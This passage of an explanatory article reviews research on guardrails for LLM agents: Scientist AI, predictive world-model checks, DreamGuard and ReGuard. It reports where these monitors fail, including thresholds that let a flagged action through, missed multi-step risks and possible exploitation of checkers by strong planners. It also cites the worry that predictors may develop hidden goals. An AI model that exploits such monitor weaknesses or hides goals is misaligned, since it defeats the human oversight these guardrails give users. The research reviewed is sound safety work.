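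LeCun and Bengio may disagree less than it seems. Scientist AI does have a training objective, which is accurate prediction, and LeCun's design keeps prediction separate from goals. Bengio told Wiblin that he wants to build agents later by using the predictor to estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Such an agent would have goals and guardrails, much as LeCun recommends.

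They still differ on two important points. Bengio thinks a predictor trained in the usual way may develop hidden goals, so he focuses mostly on how it learns. LeCun wants to hard-wire the guardrails, which makes them harder to write. Bengio would instead describe the harm in a sentence and rely on the predictor to interpret it correctly, which makes the guardrail harder to check.

### Do predictions make agents safer?

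Other researchers have built guardrails that predict the result of a software agent's action before allowing it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues ran the most informative test so far in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (November 2026), using agents built on four language models in two environments. HarnessAudit consists of digital tasks, such as filing reports, with rules about which tools and information an agent may use. IS-Bench is the set of household tasks in which hazards appear as the agent works.

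Each agent ran in three setups. In the first, it had no predictions. In the second, it could query a world model about an action before taking it, and could ignore the prediction. In the third, the world model checked every eligible action and blocked those it rated too risky, and the agent then had to propose another. The world model was normally the same language model as the agent, with different instructions.

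Each cell gives the results without predictions, with optional predictions and with enforced checks, in that order:

| Agent | Digital tasks: safety score | Digital tasks: completion score | Household tasks: % completed safely | Household tasks: % completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 | 77.6 / 77.6 / 77.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 | 96.2 / 96.8 / 92.6 |
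| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 | 98.7 / 96.6 / 94.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 | 97.5 / 95.0 / 94.0 |

Enforced checks raised the safety score of all four agents on digital tasks, though GLM and GPT also completed less. Gemini's gain of 2.7 points may be mostly chance, since the scores from repeated runs of Qwen without predictions varied by 2 points, from 76.8 to 78.8. The other three gains are probably real.

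The household results are much less encouraging. Only Gemini clearly benefited. Differences of a few points mean little here. GPT's rate of safe completion fell from 27.5% to 22% when consulting the world model was optional, but GPT never consulted it, so the predictions can't have caused the drop. The cause was probably chance or merely having the extra tool available.

Optional predictions helped little in either environment. On digital tasks, agents requested a prediction in 25% to 47% of runs and usually changed their next action. But the change turned an unsafe action into a safe one in at most 20% of the recorded cases, and never for GPT.

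Enforced checks also used more tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. The average digital task used about 135,000 tokens without predictions and 850,000 with enforced checks, or 6.3 times as many. For household tasks, enforced checks used 3.2 times as many tokens as working without predictions.

Both proposals depend on a checker that is separate from the planner, but a different model was not necessarily a better checker. Qwen's safety score on digital tasks rose by about 3 or 4 points when Gemini or DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the checker, compared with 8 when Qwen checked itself. However, these were all ordinary language models, which Bengio argues are untrustworthy monitors.

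### Accuracy several steps ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven models purely as predictors, using recorded runs. The models had to predict whether an action would be risky, up to six actions ahead on digital tasks and three on household tasks. Overall accuracy often stayed fairly high, but beyond the first step several models detected a much smaller share of the risky actions and got worse at identifying which rule an action would break. The decline wasn't steady, and Qwen-AgentWorld, a model designed to simulate agents' environments, declined comparatively little.

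Accuracy is a misleading measure of a risk predictor because most actions are safe. If 10 actions in 100 are risky, a predictor that catches two of them and raises no false alarms is 92% accurate but misses 80% of the risky actions.

Predicting harm further ahead is harder partly because the model also has to predict what the agent will do in the meantime. A model may correctly classify publishing private data as harmful but fail to predict that the agent will publish it three steps later. This is less of a problem for a guardrail that checks every action, since it has another chance to catch the harmful action before it happens. It matters more when an early action makes the harm hard to avoid.

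The predictions also depended on how the harm was specified. Models often missed risks in household tasks when they received only general safety advice or rules extracted from other tasks. Giving them the full rules for the task at hand could improve detection. This is a reason for concern about Scientist AI, whose designers hope that a sentence about harm will cover situations they never listed.

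### When the prediction is right

An accurate prediction may not prevent harm. Zhao and colleagues tested this by replacing the world model with a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment where they ran each proposed action and checked the real result. Qwen's safety score was 84.7 with the sandbox and 85.1 with the world model's predictions. GLM's score also hardly changed, but Gemini's rose from 72.2 to 82.4, and it completed no fewer tasks.

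For a single action, the sandbox is close to the perfect world model that guaranteed safe AI would ideally use. Violations remained because the sandbox showed only the immediate result of each action, under whatever safety checks were available. To do better, a proof would need to cover the whole plan and every relevant rule. None of these experiments used such a proof, so we can't tell from them whether it would work.

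Another test kept the world model's decision to allow or block an action but replaced its explanation with irrelevant text. Qwen's safety score rose to 88.6, while its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that agents don't use predictions faithfully. A simpler reading is that blocking actions provides most of the safety, and a good explanation mainly helps the agent find another way to finish the task.

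They also reversed the predictions, so that safe actions looked risky. Gemini then got a perfect safety score of 100 but a completion score of only 4.7. An agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules, so a safety score is meaningful only alongside a completion score.

A guardrail can detect a danger and still allow the action if its risk threshold is too high, as happened in one household run. An agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The world model blocked the action and returned a suggestion to switch off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulator didn't allow it, so the agent proposed pouring again. The world model flagged the live strip again, but this time it estimated the probability of an accident at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7. The guardrail therefore allowed the agent to pour, and the run failed its safety check. A threshold below 0.45 would have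 blocked the action.

These agents proposed one action at a time and did not search through thousands of plans for one that the checker would pass. The tests therefore provide little evidence about model exploitation, which either proposal would face if it were used to check a powerful planner.

### DreamGuard

Checking takes much less computation if the world model is small. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) uses a compact neural network that keeps a running summary of what an agent has done. Before each action, the network predicts the next summary and calculates two scores, one for immediate danger and one for risk that has built up over several steps. For example, an agent might leak an internal file through a series of routine-looking steps, by finding the file, moving it to a shared folder and then creating a public link.

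To teach the network about such sequences, Lin and colleagues labelled the first harmful action in each recorded run and gave the steps just before it partial risk labels, with lower values for earlier steps. The network therefore treats actions as harmful if they resemble the labelled examples, so nobody has to write a definition of harm, but there is also none to read.

DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds per check, whereas SafePred, the method on which Zhao and colleagues modelled their predictions, took between 7 and 19 seconds in the same tests. Its detection results varied:

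| Benchmark | Harmful runs detected | Safe runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift (risk that builds up) | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard stepped in an average of 3.6 steps before the first harmful action. But it had learned from other runs of that benchmark, so this was its easiest test. The detection and false-alarm rates Lin and colleagues report there are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests the test had only 27 harmful and 27 safe runs. The other three benchmarks better indicate how DreamGuard would perform on unfamiliar agents, and on those it missed about a quarter of the harmful runs. It also interrupted 29% of safe runs on AgentDojo, which would make it hard to use in practice.

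Lin and colleagues set the thresholds using safe SafetyDrift runs and kept them for the other benchmarks, where the target for false alarms no longer held. Scientist AI would face a similar problem, because α has a predictable effect only if the system's probabilities are accurate in the situations where people use it.

### Recovering instead of refusing

DreamGuard can stop an action but can't suggest a safer one. Blocking an action is usually enough to keep an agent from sending an email, but it isn't enough for a car already heading towards a wall. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, October 2025) presents ReGuard, a guardrail that takes over and steers the agent back to safety. ReGuard extends the safe sets used for robots to agents that read text descriptions of their surroundings.

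ReGuard is a small language model trained by trial and error in a simulator. When it predicts that an action would make failure unavoidable, it substitutes the action it rates safest, as the latent safety filter for robot arms does.

In a driving simulation, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs when it did all the steering. A version that had the car's exact position did so in 85.2% of runs, and GPT-5, with its reasoning set to the minimum and no special training, did so in 39.5%.

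Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to monitor three other language models as they drove. ReGuard raised the share of safe arrivals more than any other guardrail they tried. A guardrail that stopped the run had the fewest crashes, but it did not increase the number of safe arrivals, and it avoided crashes only because the simulation let it freeze the car at the moment of danger.

Adding a recovery system to that second guardrail barely helped, because the guardrail had learned to recognise only actions that would cause a crash immediately. By the time it flagged an action, a crash was often unavoidable. The designers of a Scientist AI guardrail would therefore need to ask about harm far enough ahead for the default action to prevent it. A proof would similarly have to show that a safe action remains available after each step.

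ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover. It detected only 56% of the actions that led to a situation it couldn't escape. It still crashed or left the road in 18.8% of the runs in which it did all the steering.

ReGuard also reduced failures when it could only give advice. Another language model played a human driver, and ReGuard advised the driver when the intended action looked dangerous. Pandya and colleagues told ReGuard which action was safe so that they could test only its skill at giving advice. The failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. It fell much less, from 67.8% to 57.1%, when the simulated driver listened only to urgent warnings.

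In a third test, a shopping assistant had to bring a basket below $50 by removing at most five items before checkout. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting baskets, as did GPT-4o without special training. The model ReGuard was built from succeeded with five.

All these tasks have a simple measure of how close the agent is to failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in the budget. ReGuard needs a simulator that reports this number reliably after every action. No one has an equally clear measure of how close an assistant is to betraying a confidence.
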